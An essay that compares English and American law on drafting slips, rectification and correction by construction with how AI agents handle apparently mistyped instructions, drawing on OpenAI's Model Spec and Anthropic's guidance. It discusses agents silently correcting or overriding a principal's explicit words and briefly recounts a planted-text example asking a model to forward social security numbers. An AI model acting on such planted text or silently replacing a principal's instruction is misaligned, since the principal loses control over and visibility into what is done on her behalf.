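# Mistake, reformation and scrivener's error as precedents for AI that corrects evident errors in instructions

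## What a slip is and how the law can respond to one

A scrivener's error is a clerical or drafting mistake in putting an intended meaning into writing, such as a wrong date, a missing "not" or an extra zero in a figure. The name comes from scriveners, who wrote out deeds and contracts for other people. Courts have dealt with such mistakes in leases, wills, contracts and legislation for centuries, and have developed rules for when a judge may give effect to what the author meant and when the judge must apply the words as written.

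AI agents raise the same problem outside the courtroom. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks for someone, such as deleting files or placing orders, with little supervision. The person or organisation whose instructions it carries out is its principal, a term from agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Principals sometimes mistype, and an agent that follows the typed words exactly can do damage its principal never wanted. An agent that readily changes the words to improve them can do a different kind of damage.

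### What people write and what they mean

People often understand each other even when one of them uses the wrong words. The judge Lord Hoffmann explained how in *Mannai Investment Co Ltd v Eagle Star Life Assurance Co Ltd* (Estates Gazette), a 1997 case in the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court. A tenant of offices in Jermyn Street, London, had one chance to end its ten-year lease early, by a notice expiring on 13 January 1995, but it wrote 12 January in the notice. Market rents had fallen since the lease began, so the landlord had good reason to keep the tenant, and it argued that the notice had no effect.

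Hoffmann began with ordinary speech. When Mrs Malaprop, the muddled speaker in Sheridan's comedy *The Rivals*, calls someone "as obstinate as an allegory on the banks of the Nile", the audience understands that she means "alligator". If an acquaintance asks a man "And how is Mary?" and the man's wife is called Jane, he still knows that the question is about his wife. Hoffmann therefore distinguished the meaning of words, which one can look up, from what a person using them would be understood to mean, which also depends on the background. The landlord knew the lease and could see that the tenant wanted to leave on the day it allowed. Three of the five judges held the notice valid.

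A lease notice resembles an instruction more closely than a contract does, because one person writes it alone and another has to act on it. The tenant's "12 January" was a slip, meaning that the words failed to express what their author meant when writing them. An unwise choice does express what the author meant, even if the author later regrets it or other people think it foolish. If the tenant had given notice for the right day and rents had then doubled, it might have regretted the notice, but the notice would not have contained a slip. The distinction depends on what the author meant at the time of writing, and the size of the resulting harm is at best a clue to that.

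Suppose a company's policy is to keep backups for 30 days, and a manager tells an AI agent to "delete all backups newer than 30 days". Following the order literally would delete every backup the policy requires and leave the expired ones. Replacing "newer" with "older" would make the order match the policy. The manager has almost surely slipped, because people often mix up such opposites and it is hard to think of a routine reason for wanting what the words say.

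The order might not be a slip, because the manager could have an unusual reason for it. Suppose malicious software got into the company's systems 30 days ago and has been copying itself into each new backup since. The manager may then want to delete only the recent backups. An agent that "corrected" her order would delete the old, clean copies, the only ones worth having. That would be a false correction, which is a change to an instruction that the author meant as written.

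The other case looks milder but is harder to interpret. An office that orders 10 boxes of paper a month asks its agent for 100. An extra zero is among the most common typing errors, and an order ten times the usual size should prompt a check. But an order for 100 boxes is not absurd. The office may have a large mailing to print, a supplier may have announced a price rise, or someone may want to order less often. The order may also be intentional but unwise, placed by a manager who has not considered where to store 100 boxes. If the figure is a slip, the right one is less certain than it seems, because the writer may have wanted 10 boxes or may have been counting in reams.

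An English judge drew much the same line in the 1970s, in a case that the judges in *Mannai* discussed at length. A landlord could end a lease in September 1975. In September 1974 he sent a notice that gave the year as 1973. Goulding J held that the notice was valid for 1975, since nobody can mean to end a lease a year ago and 1975 was the only year the landlord could have had in mind. He added that if the typist had put 1976, the error would probably have been incurable. The tenant might have suspected a slip, but the landlord might have meant 1976 because he didn't know his rights under the lease. The backup order resembles the notice for 1973, though imperfectly, since it is possible to delete new backups but not to end a lease in the past. The order for 100 boxes resembles a notice for 1976, since whoever gave it might have meant 100.

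### What a court can do with a flawed text

A court's mildest response is to interpret the text. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary of *Arnold (Respondent) v Britton and others (Appellants)* (2015), a dispute over holiday chalets, a court does this by finding what a reasonable person with the parties' shared background knowledge would have understood their language to mean. The parties' private intentions do not count. Interpretation often settles the matter without anyone having to say that the text contains a mistake.

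When a document contains an obvious mistake, a court can correct it by construction, which means reading the document as if the mistake had been put right, without changing the text itself. *Mannai* is an example. Penningtons' *No Rainy Sky over the Gower Peninsula*, a law firm's note, quotes Hoffmann in a later case as saying that there is no limit to the "red ink" a court may use, provided it is clear that something has gone wrong with the language and clear what a reasonable person would have taken the parties to mean. The note adds the restriction that matters most in practice, which is that a court may not search for mistakes in order to rescue someone from a bad bargain.

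Legislation also contains slips, though few are as obvious as one that Lady Rose, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, describes in *When Homer nods*, her lecture on the subject (Rose, 2024). A Belgian lawyer studying a regulation on the price of medical goods found a six-step recipe for white asparagus gratin in the middle of it.

In reformation, which English lawyers call rectification, the court orders a change to the document itself so that it matches what the parties actually agreed. Trans-Lex's *American Restatement 2nd of the Law of Contracts*, an online text of a leading summary of American contract law, allows this when a writing fails to express the agreement because both parties were mistaken about what it contained. A one-sided mistake can be enough if the other party caused it by fraud or misrepresentation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Reformation*, a page from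 an archived manual for government lawyers. The same page notes that claimants nearly always seek reformation as a first step, then ask the court for something else based on the corrected document. Reformation differs from correction by construction mainly in the evidence involved. A document can look flawless and still record the wrong deal, in which case only earlier drafts, letters or testimony will show the error.

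A court can also set the contract aside, a remedy called rescission. The textbook chapter *Mistake*, from LibreTexts, lists it with reformation among the remedies for mistake. Rescission suits cases where there is no sound agreement to restore, for instance because the parties wrote down exactly what they intended but were wrong about the thing they were buying and selling. Courts do not always grant relief for such a mistake. Under the Restatement, a party who knows that his knowledge of the facts is limited, but treats it as sufficient, bears the risk of being wrong.

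The remaining option is to enforce the text as written, which can be harsh, as *Arnold v Britton* shows. Tenants of chalets at a leisure park in Wales had promised to pay a yearly service charge that began at £90. In 25 of the leases it rose by 10 per cent every year, compounded. For a lease granted in 1980, the charge would have passed £2,500 in 2015 and would pass £550,000 by 2072. The tenants said that the clause could not mean this, but four of the five justices held that it did. The wording was clear, inflation had run above 10 per cent for years when many of the leases were drafted, and each side could be seen as having gambled on inflation. According to the UK Supreme Court summary, it is not a court's job to relieve a party of the consequences of imprudence or poor advice. Lord Carnwath, dissenting, thought the result so commercially improbable that only the clearest words could justify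 it. In effect, the justices disagreed about how much an alarming outcome proves about what people meant when they signed.

Courts have also enforced words that they admitted were a slip. In 1942 the Court of Appeal considered a landlord's notice that said 21 December where the lease required 25 December. Lord Greene said "The whole thing was obviously a slip", but he held the notice invalid even if the tenant was certain what the landlord wanted. The majority in *Mannai* abandoned that approach in 1997.

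### What an AI agent can do

An agent that suspects a slip can respond in five ways. It can do what the words say (literal compliance), act on the presumed meaning without telling the principal (silent correction), act on the presumed meaning and report what it did, ask the principal before acting (a query), or decline the task. The table applies each response to the two examples.

| Course | Backups "newer than 30 days" | 100 boxes of paper |
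|---|---|---|
| Literal compliance | Destroys every backup the policy protects | Brings in 90 surplus boxes, if the figure was a slip |
| Silent correction | Deletes the old backups; a manager who meant "newer" believes the infected copies are gone and the clean ones safe | Orders 10; an office with a large mailing finds out when the paper runs short |
| Correct and report | Deletes the old backups and tells the manager, who may learn too late that the clean copies are gone | Orders 10 and tells the manager, who can order 90 more |
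| Query | Leaves all the backups in place until the manager answers | Holds up the order until the manager answers |
| Decline | Leaves all the backups in place and the job undone | Leaves the office to order its own paper |

The right response depends on more than how likely it is that the manager slipped. A slip is far more probable with the backups than with the paper, but a wrong guess about the paper means a second delivery, while either reading of the backup order leads to a deletion that may be permanent. A report is most useful while the principal can still act on it.

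The courses do not correspond exactly to the court's five responses. Enforcing a text as written resembles literal compliance, although a court does it only after hearing argument. A judge who corrects a document does so openly, with reasons, in front of the people it affects, so the natural counterpart is correcting and reporting. Silent correction has its counterpart in social life. Hoffmann remarked that the man whose wife is called Jane might answer "Very well, thank you" and let the error pass to avoid embarrassment, which is harmless because nothing depends on the answer.

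An AI agent is better placed than a judge to ask what an instruction was meant to say. A contract usually reaches a court after the parties have fallen out, when each has a financial stake in how he remembers his own intentions. A will reaches court after its author has died. An agent reads the instruction before any dispute, often when its principal can still be asked and has no motive to lie about what she meant. The agent is worse placed in other ways, since it hears no opposing argument and there may be nobody to review its interpretation before it acts. Developers have begun to write their own guidance for suspected mistakes, including OpenAI in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave.

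### Why look to the law at all

*Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) offers a reason to draw on court decisions instead of only training a model on thousands of garbled instructions. The article concerns the alignment problem, the challenge of getting AI systems to identify what people want and carry it out consistently with human values. Boeglin argues that legal writers have mostly treated law as a way to police misaligned systems. He would also use it as a source of worked solutions for AI to copy, even where the law does not bind the AI. At present, an AI system cannot be a legal agent, owe fiduciary duties or be sued for breach of contract.

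He calls one part of alignment divination, meaning uncovering people's objectives from their words and actions. He illustrates the danger with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and forgot that this would include his food. He also borrows a thought experiment about a robot that has to move a box across an office as fast as possible and knocks over a valuable vase on the way. The robot's instruction is incomplete, which is a different defect from a slip. Midas is a borderline case, because he chose his words deliberately but failed to think them through.

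The rules of agency law that Boeglin sets out apply more directly to slips. A human agent has authority to do what he can reasonably infer that the principal wants, given what the principal has conveyed and what the agent knows or should know. That gives him some licence to read "newer" as "older". Unless the instruction is illegal or the principal's mental capacity is in doubt, the agent generally may not put his own view of the principal's interests in place of the instruction, so a manager who really wants 100 boxes should get them. An agent who should realise that an order is open to conflicting readings ordinarily has no authority to act until he has asked. ChatGPT's agent, as OpenAI launched it in 2025, asked permission before every action of consequence. Boeglin calls this perhaps wise at an early stage but untenable in the long run if such assistants are to be useful.

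He gives four reasons for preferring law to rival sources of norms. First, developers have to keep their systems within the law anyway. Second, centuries of real disputes have tested legal rules. Third, a model can learn from the large record of decided cases. Fourth, in a democracy, law has a better claim to general acceptance than any one school of ethics. The second reason is the strongest for slips, because judges had to decide whether 12 January could be read as 13 January and explain why. The third needs qualifying, because people resolve most obvious slips without going to court, so the law reports overrepresent the doubtful and bitterly contested ones. The fourth matters little when the text is a stationery order.

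Boeglin also considers objections, among them that law is flawed and incomplete, and that some of its rules depend on human psychology. He concedes that the last is not easy to dismiss and that some legal concepts may fit AI badly. His article closes by calling for work on how particular doctrines might carry over to AI. It does not discuss mistake, reformation or scrivener's error, but these are obvious candidates because each addresses a question that an AI agent faces with the manager's order, namely when it may act on what its principal evidently meant instead of what she wrote, and on what evidence.

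## How AI models are told to treat a suspected mistake, and what they do

OpenAI's Model Spec contains a rule for mistyped instructions. The October 2025 version ranks every instruction by its source (OpenAI, 2025). Root rules come only from the Spec, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System rules, which OpenAI can vary by product, rank next, followed by instructions from developers, who build applications on the models, and then instructions from users. Guidelines have the least authority, and context alone can override them. In these terms, an agent's principal is usually a developer or a user.

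Before acting, the model should collect every instruction that might bear on the request and determine which ones apply. An instruction does not apply if it conflicts with one of higher authority, if a later message at the same level replaces it, or if it is "suspected to be mistaken". The model should typically ignore instructions that do not apply.

The clause refers the model to a longer passage on the letter and spirit of instructions, where OpenAI explains what to do when a user may have made a mistake, such as leaving out a "not" or giving contradictory details that suggest mistyping or a lapse of memory. The model should then lean towards asking for confirmation or clarification before it takes "any potentially costly actions". Taken alone, the clause would be a strange way to treat a slip, because an agent that suspected an extra zero in an order for 100 boxes of paper would ignore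 the order and buy none.

The same treatment covers instructions that seem at odds with what the user otherwise appears to want and instructions whose origin is doubtful, perhaps because the user pasted in text without reading it carefully. Grouping them makes practical sense because an agent often can't tell at first which kind it has. An order to delete recent backups could be a slip, a deliberate choice made for an unusual reason, or a line that an attacker planted, and asking the manager one question would help in all three cases.

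OpenAI's worked examples in this passage concern planted text, not slips. In one, a user asks for an email summarising a pasted article on productivity, which ends with a request to search the user's mail for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The approved response is to draft the summary, point out the odd request and send nothing unless the user asks again. The same approach would suit many slips, since an agent with a long list of jobs, one of which looks mistyped, can get on with the others while it waits for an answer.

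### When to ask and when to guess

How much harm an action can do depends largely on its side effects, which OpenAI says include spending money, sending emails and deleting files. The model should prefer steps that are easy to reverse. Before an irreversible step, it should consider backing up the current state or doing a dry run (rehearsing the action without carrying it out). If a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, for example, it should offer to archive them instead, so the user can recover any that turn out to matter.

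Where little is at stake, the model has more freedom. If the user's intent is unclear, it can give an answer that works under several interpretations, or make a safe guess and state its assumptions. The second option is close to correcting a mistake and reporting the correction. The passage does not list silent correction among the approved responses to a suspected mistake, but it does not expressly forbid it for trivial errors, and reporting every misspelling would annoy users.

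OpenAI also wants to limit how often the model asks questions. The model should assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and should not ask about trivial matters. If an agent asks for approval at every small step, its user may start approving everything out of habit, which is poor protection against mistakes.

Alternatively, the agent and the user can agree on the limits of a job at the start. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London from 15 to 18 March and tells the agent to book everything. The agent first reads back the dates, the area for the hotel and a budget of $4,000. A user who had typed the wrong month would have a good chance of noticing it then, and the agent would need to ask only one question for the whole trip. Once they agree on the limits, the agent must keep to them even if exceeding them seems to be in the user's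 interest.

With that last requirement, OpenAI tries to limit how far the model may look past literal wording. The model should consider the purpose behind an instruction, but it must not pursue goals that the instruction neither states nor logically requires. For instance, it may advise a user on a quarrel with a colleague, but it may not write to the colleague on its own initiative. Reading "newer" as "older" falls somewhere between the two, because the agent would be serving what it takes to be the manager's purpose by doing the opposite of what she wrote.

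### The revision of October 2026

This guidance developed alongside AI agents. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a September 2025 revision clarified how to handle mistaken instructions and introduced the rules on side effects and agreed limits. OpenAI added those rules after releasing ChatGPT's agent. An agent with access to files can do permanent damage if it misreads an instruction, while a chatbot that misreads a question usually wastes a minute of someone's time.

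OpenAI revised the Spec again on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models now take more consequential actions and need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. The new version is built on five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. The ranking of instructions now falls under that value, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). OpenAI describes following an instruction as more than reading its words literally.

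Much of the substance is the same in the old and new versions of OpenAI's Model Spec. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared them in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. He welcomed a longer discussion of letter and spirit, under which the model should try to cover every reading of an ambiguous request, and otherwise ask or offer a safer alternative. The discussion also covers requests the user might regret on reflection, which are more often unwise choices than slips. 日本時事新聞 does not list the treatment of mistyped instructions among the changes.

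The change that matters most for slips is to the principle that a model should control and communicate side effects. In 2025 this was a root rule, so no developer or user could remove it. It is now a user-level principle, which either can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the demotion, though he reports the view of Opus, one of Anthropic's models, that it makes no functional difference given what users could already do. That view has some merit, since users could always widen an agent's limits by agreement.

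But if a principal can switch off a safeguard with an instruction, she can also switch it off by mistake. Suppose the manager means to write "Do not delete files without asking me" and leaves out the "not". Her sentence reads as explicit permission to delete files without asking, so the agent would skip the question that might have caught the error. An agent should therefore be at least as suspicious of an odd waiver as of an odd order, and confirm it before relying on it.

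The revised principle is stricter about side effects. According to 日本時事新聞, a model needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that burden the user well beyond what the request naturally implies, or that harm other people beyond what social norms allow. This weighs against silent correction, because an agent that reads "newer" as "older" and goes ahead will delete files that nobody explicitly told it to delete.

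*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports similar guidance in the spec's new section on context. When matters are unclear, sensitive or expensive, a model should disclose its assumption or ask rather than decide silently. One of OpenAI's examples is an agent that pays invoices automatically but checks with the user when a supplier's bank details have changed. The agent can ask without first working out whether the new details are genuine, a typing error or a fraud.

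The same section limits how an agent can use its knowledge of a principal's habits. The agent must distinguish what the user said from what it has inferred, and a preference inferred from context may never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. If an office usually orders 10 boxes, the agent therefore has good reason to query an order for 100, but it may not order 10 and treat the matter as settled.

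日本時事新聞 describes a similar case. A user who once asked the model to stop him ordering sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. OpenAI counts both placing the order without comment and refusing it as violations. The model should ask whether he intends an exception or would like to wait before deciding. He plainly wants the cake, so his request isn't a slip, but here too OpenAI treats an earlier statement as a reason to ask and leaves the decision to the user.

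### How sure the model must be

None of these rules specifies how confident the model must be that there is a mistake. In the 2025 text, an instruction stops applying when the model suspects a mistake, and the model takes special care when the user "may have made a mistake". Both expressions suggest a low threshold. That is sensible if the model responds by asking a question, because a groundless suspicion then only briefly interrupts the principal. It is much less sensible if the model ignores the instruction or acts on a different one. A suspicion strong enough to justify asking the manager what she meant by "newer" is far too weak to justify deleting her old backups. OpenAI does not explain in either passage how much stronger the suspicion must be before the model may ignore an instruction instead of asking about it.

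Examples could make up for the missing figure if they showed where the threshold lies. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The invoice example supports his complaint, since hardly anyone would object to a question about changed bank details. A more instructive example would show what the agent should do with an invoice from a familiar supplier, payable to the usual account, for three times the usual amount, since seasonal businesses often receive such invoices.

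Anthropic takes a more general approach. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret what people want neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so offering only one could be too literal. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want its content changed, so rewriting the argument would be too liberal.

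The formula covers both relevant errors, since following a slip is too literal and making a false correction is too liberal. Both examples, however, concern how much a person wants done. The person asking for a synonym has used the right words but left part of the request unstated. The manager who types "newer" for "older" has made a complete request, but it is the wrong one. A model could handle the synonym and essay requests perfectly without having a standard for how much evidence it needs before treating a word as a mistake.

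### From rules to behaviour

OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that the models in its products did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Cornelißen quotes the same admission from the October 2026 version. In between, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented tests of how well models follow the Spec. The Spec covers subjects from dangerous requests to tone of voice, so a model could do well overall and still regularly fail to notice that an instruction is missing a "not".

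ClarEval, SWE-Clar and CONTRA, all from 2026, look more closely at whether coding agents ask for clarification when requirements are unclear. Such tests mostly concern missing information, and success there may not carry over to slips. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that sorts customers but does not say by what. The agent has to choose something before it can write the code, so it will come across the gap as it works. But if the programmer writes "ascending" and means "descending", the agent can write the code without difficulty. It will notice the error only if it compares the instruction with something else, such as the heading of the report where the list will appear.

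A direct test would start from an instruction whose purpose is clear from the surrounding files, change one word or digit, and compare the agent's behaviour on the two versions. It would also need instructions that look odd but are deliberate, like an order to delete only the recent backups after an infection. Without those, an agent that questioned everything would score perfectly, and so would one that "corrected" everything unusual. The test would also need to record whether the agent asks before or after acting, because asking the manager about a deletion afterwards can't prevent it.

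Developers can also put safeguards around the model. OpenAI introduced always-on agents called dots in September 2026. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists several protections, including a separate check before the agents act. A check that tests only whether the principal authorised the action will pass a mistyped order, because she did authorise it. To catch the error, the check would have to compare the order with her purpose.

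### The backup order under these rules

Under the Model Spec, the effect of the conflict between the manager's order and the company's 30-day policy depends on where the agent learned of the policy. If the developer put it in the agent's standing instructions and the manager is an ordinary user, the policy outranks her order, and the agent must not delete the recent backups, whether or not her order was a mistake. The agent still has no instruction to delete the old ones, because a policy of keeping backups for 30 days does not require deleting them afterward.

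The agent more likely found the policy in a file or remembers it from an earlier conversation. By default, OpenAI gives the contents of files and tool results no authority, although the model can treat them as authoritative when a higher-ranking instruction delegates authority to them. Without such an instruction, the policy is evidence that the manager may have made a mistake, but it cannot override her order. Since deletion may be permanent, the agent should ask first.

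The agent can make its question useful by first doing a dry run that lists the backups each reading of the instruction would destroy. A manager who sees last night's backup at the top of the list will spot her error faster than one who is asked "Are you sure?". Making a spare copy of everything first would usually be prudent too, but if the recent backups contain malicious software, the agent would copy that as well.

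If the manager does not answer, the 2025 rules allow the agent to make reasonable assumptions if the result is acceptable across the plausible scenarios and avoids significant risks that she has not approved. Neither deletion passes that test, because each would destroy what the other would preserve, so the agent should leave the backups alone. The paper order is easier, because ordering 10 boxes now and asking about the other 90 does little harm on either reading, unless the office needs all 100 at once or the supplier's discount depends on the quantity.

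## Mistakes that are obvious from the document itself

OpenAI's guidance leaves open when a model may act on a corrected version of an instruction. English judges have a test for much the same decision. If a reader with some knowledge of a document's background can find a mistake in the document itself, a judge can correct it by construction.

The usual statement of the test comes from *East v Pantiles (Plant Hire) Ltd* (1982), a dispute about a date in a lease. Mary East let premises from 1 August 1972, with rent due each year on 14 August, 1 November, 1 February and 1 May. To raise the rent in August 1979, she had to post a notice before the last two full quarters began, and she posted it on 26 January. Her tenants argued that the quarter beginning on 1 May ran until 13 August, which made the notice late. East replied that "14 August" was an obvious clerical error for 1 August, and the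 trial judge agreed.

As the Estates Gazette reported, Brightman LJ said in the Court of Appeal that a judge may correct a document in this way only if there is a clear mistake on the face of the document and it is clear what correction would cure it. An experienced reader would say to himself, "Of course X is a mistake for Y".

He then refused to change the date. The landlord's and tenants' copies of the lease had been typed separately, in different layouts, and both said 14 August, which ruled out a copying error. The landlord could also end the lease if rent was 21 days late, and tenants facing that penalty ought to be able to rely on the dates in it. The clause was eccentric but workable. East won anyway, because the quarters ran from the first of the month whatever day the rent fell due.

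Courts readily correct other slips. In *Wilson v Wilson* (1854), which Brightman cited, a separation agreement promised to protect the husband against his own debts, and the House of Lords read this as his wife's debts. Maitland Chambers' *Littman & Anor v Aspen Oil (Broking) Ltd* (2005) summarises a case in which the court read "landlord" as "tenant". One party argued that the error was a different one, involving whole lines of text, but the court called this fanciful. A rival correction casts doubt on the obvious one only if it is realistic.

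### The price of the Wandsworth flats

In *Chartbrook Ltd v Persimmon Homes Ltd & Ors* (2009), the House of Lords dealt with a mistake much larger than a wrong word. In 2001 the landowner Chartbrook agreed that Persimmon, a housebuilder, would develop a site in Wandsworth, London, sell the flats and pay for the land. The price of the land included a fixed rate per square foot and an "Additional Residential Payment", defined as 23.4% of the price achieved for each flat "in excess of" a minimum guaranteed value, less certain selling costs.

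For a typical flat of 700 square feet, the minimum value was £53,438. Leaving the selling costs aside, the parties did the sum in different orders:

- Chartbrook: 23.4% × (sale price − £53,438)
- Persimmon: (23.4% × sale price) − £53,438, or nothing if the result is negative

On a flat sold for £250,000, Chartbrook would receive an extra £45,996 by its own method and £5,062 by Persimmon's. Over the whole development the figures were £4,484,862 and £897,051.

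Chartbrook's reading fit the grammar better, and the trial judge and two of the three judges in the Court of Appeal accepted it. Lord Hoffmann thought it made no commercial sense. The parties had expected such a flat to sell for about £200,000. On Chartbrook's method, the "additional" payment would be due unless the price fell below £53,438, so it was hardly additional. That figure was a careful estimate of the land's share of a flat's value, and Hoffmann asked why anyone guarding against a collapse in the housing market would have picked it rather than £50,000 or £60,000. On Persimmon's method, the extra payment began when a flat sold for more than about £228,000, a little above the expected price, which is where one would expect a share in a rising market to begin.

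Persimmon won, although its version required the court to rearrange the definition. Hoffmann made his remark about unlimited "red ink" in that context. He also read Brightman's phrase "on the face of the document" less strictly, because a judge must always consider the background.

In *Real property, real impact*, Greenhill and Petrides (2026) regard this as a considerable extension, in which Hoffmann turned a rule for obvious clerical errors into a tool for interpreting a disputed formula according to its purpose. Greenhill had been one of Persimmon's barristers, so he is not complaining about the result. But three judges had already read the definition and enforced it as written, which makes it hard to say that any experienced reader would see the mistake. Hoffmann admitted that one reader may find absurd what another finds merely odd, and that no statement of principle can always prevent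 such disagreement.

The court did not use the most direct evidence, which was letters from before the contract that, according to Greenhill and Petrides, showed the parties had agreed on the lower sum. English judges do not use negotiations to interpret a contract. One reason, which Lord Hope gave in *Chartbrook*, is that people sign a formal contract to end arguments about what they said beforehand. An order to an AI agent seldom has that purpose. If the manager discussed the backups with her agent the day before she gave the order, those messages are among the best evidence of what she meant.

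### A rent that could pass £76 million

The Court of Appeal's *MonSolar IQ Ltd v Woden Park Ltd* (2021) concerned a mistake in arithmetic. MonSolar rented 15 acres near Cardiff for a solar farm, for 25 and a half years from July 2013, at £15,000 a year. The lease adjusted the rent every July using the Retail Prices Index (RPI), a measure of consumer prices in the United Kingdom:

Revised rent = rent payable before the review × (RPI for this May ÷ RPI for May 2013)

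The fraction measures all the inflation since the lease began, but the rent it multiplies already includes all of that inflation except the latest year's. Each review therefore applies every past increase again, and by the twenty-fifth review the rent includes the first year's inflation 25 times.

Fancourt J, the trial judge, illustrated this with inflation of 5% a year, adding the percentages without compounding. The last column below gives the rent if it had followed the index.

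| Review | Index | Rent under the formula | Rent in line with the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | £15,000 | £15,000 |
| Year 1 | 105 | £15,000 × 1.05 = £15,750 | £15,750 |
| Year 2 | 110 | £15,750 × 1.10 = £17,325 | £16,500 |
| Year 3 | 115 | £17,325 × 1.15 = £19,923.75 | £17,250 |

The gap looks tolerable after three years. But if prices rise at a steady rate *g*, the rent after *n* reviews is £15,000 × (1 + *g*)^(*n*(*n* + 1)/2), whereas the exponent under ordinary indexation is *n*. After 25 reviews, the exponents are 325 and 25.

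The tenant assumed inflation of 2.855%, the average over the 20 years before the lease, and calculated a rent of just over £76 million by year 25. (That is roughly what 24 reviews produce, and a twenty-fifth would double it.) Ordinary indexation would have given less than £30,000. The landlord assumed 1% inflation, which gave a rent of £380,660 in year 25, still about 20 times what ordinary indexation at 1% would produce. By July 2020, the actual increase in prices since the start of the lease was 16.9%, while the rent had risen by 83.1%.

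A huge rent does not by itself prove a drafting mistake, because a tenant may have made a bad bargain or won a concession elsewhere. The Court of Appeal distinguished the chalet leases in *Arnold v Britton* on this ground, since their charges were ruinous but not irrational. MonSolar's formula produced results that no one could have a reason to want. If prices rise by 10% in the first year and stay level in the second, the formula multiplies the rent by 1.1 twice, giving £18,150. If prices stay level first and then rise by 10%, it gives £16,500, although total inflation is the same. The rent could also keep rising while prices fell, provided prices stayed above their May 2013 level.

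The landlord suggested that the formula might have made up for a low starting rent. Nugee LJ, who gave the leading judgment, replied that this might explain a clause that favoured the landlord, but not one so arbitrary. The landlord would not have gained much from the formula either. The same man had controlled both companies and signed for both, as part of a plan to sell the lease, the planning permission and the grid connection as a package, and no well-advised buyer would have taken on such a rent.

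It was also easy to see how the drafter had gone wrong. There are two sound ways to link a rent to an index:

- Correction A: £15,000 × (RPI for this May ÷ RPI for May 2013)
- Correction B: last year's rent × (RPI for this May ÷ RPI for last May)

The drafter had taken last year's rent from B and the fraction from A. Drafting manuals warn against this error. A court can correct a mistake without knowing how it happened, but a plausible explanation makes it more certain that there was a mistake.

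It didn't matter which of the two possible corrections the drafter had in mind, because the tenant owed the same rent under either, in every year and at any rate of inflation. Fancourt J thought that they gave different results and chose B, because he believed that A left out compounding. But the index is already compounded. If something costs £100 and prices rise by 2% a year, it costs £102 after one year and £104.04 after two. Correction A multiplies £100 by 1.0404, while B multiplies £102 by 1.02, and both give £104.04. Multiplying the yearly fractions in B together cancels every RPI figure between the first and the last, which leaves A.

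The landlord then suggested that the parties might have meant the rent never to fall. With that rule added, A and B can give different rents. Suppose the index goes from 100 to 110, drops to 105 and returns to 110. Under A the rent reaches £16,500 and stays there. Under B it stays at £16,500 during the fall, then rises to £17,286 when the index recovers. The Court of Appeal accepted that the drafter had expected rents to rise, but nothing suggested that he had tried to forbid a fall and failed. Such a rule would have been a new term, unrelated to the mistake in the formula.

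### Likely mistakes without a certain cure

Nineteen days earlier, in *Britvic Plc v Britvic Pensions Ltd* (2021), the same court, the Court of Appeal, had refused to correct a word that it thought was quite possibly a mistake. Under a soft-drinks company's pension scheme, pensions rose each year with the RPI, up to a cap, "or any other rate decided by the Principal Employer". The members said that "other" was a mistake for "higher". The trial judge agreed, partly because papers given to members when they moved from earlier schemes had promised guaranteed increases.

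The appeal judges held that "other" meant higher or lower. Sir Geoffrey Vos said there might well have been a mistake, in a passage the Court of Appeal later relied on in *Project Angel Bidco Limited v Axis Managing Agency Limited & Ors* (2024). He thought it "suspiciously likely" that the drafter had copied the rule from one old scheme without noticing that another, for executives, had no similar rule. But replacing "other" with "higher" was only one of several reasonable ways to correct the rule. The drafter might instead have set a range within which the employer could choose. Pensioners would receive different amounts under these versions, and nothing in the scheme or its background showed which was right.

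*Project Angel* concerned a dispute over a single letter in an insurance policy. A company buying a construction business had taken out insurance in case the sellers' promises about the business were false. A schedule marked the promises about bribery as "Covered", but the policy elsewhere excluded losses arising from "any liability or actual or alleged non-compliance" with anti-bribery laws, which removed nearly all of that cover. The buyer, claiming £5 million, argued that the first "or" should be "for", so that the exclusion would apply only where there was a liability for breaking those laws.

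Two of the three judges disagreed. Insurers had a sensible reason to exclude losses from mere allegations, because a company can lose its main customer over a rumour of bribery, and the parties had negotiated the exclusion in detail. It was also unclear where any mistake lay, since the drafter might have mistyped the exclusion or wrongly marked the bribery promises as covered. Adding an "f" was the smaller correction, but the Court of Appeal held that this was no reason to prefer it.

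The majority recalled an even clearer example from 1815. A lease let the landlord evict a tenant who broke any of the promises "hereinafter contained", but no promises by the tenant followed. The lease plainly contained an error, but the judge could not tell whether those words were a mistake or the drafter had left out some later promises.

Phillips LJ, dissenting in *Project Angel*, wrote that when he first read the definition he assumed an "f" was missing. He thought it far less natural to change all eight bribery entries in the schedule, which would leave the awkward wording of the exclusion untouched. His view is hard to dismiss, and one of the judges in the majority said he had not found the case easy. A language model would probably supply the "f" too, because people usually write "liability for". But the fact that a correction reads naturally is weak evidence that the author had no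 reason for the awkward wording, and here the insurers had one.

Later decisions have left the test much as it was. Reed Smith's *Rectification by construction* reports that the Court of Appeal restated it in *International Entertainment Holdings v Allianz*, adding that a judge will not usually correct a clause when several corrections are possible. The High Court did correct a clause in *Renishaw PLC v Ross Trustees Services Limited & Anor* (2025). An engineering company's pension rules guaranteed that a member's yearly pension would not be less than his "Pension Account", a lump sum built up over his career. As written, the rule would have paid out the whole sum every year, raising the scheme's liabilities from just over £140 million to nearly £1.6 billion. The judge corrected it to refer to the annual pension that the lump sum could buy. The Court of Appeal had overruled the same judge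 in *Britvic*, but this time the scheme had always paid pensions on the corrected basis and the members' representative did not oppose the change.

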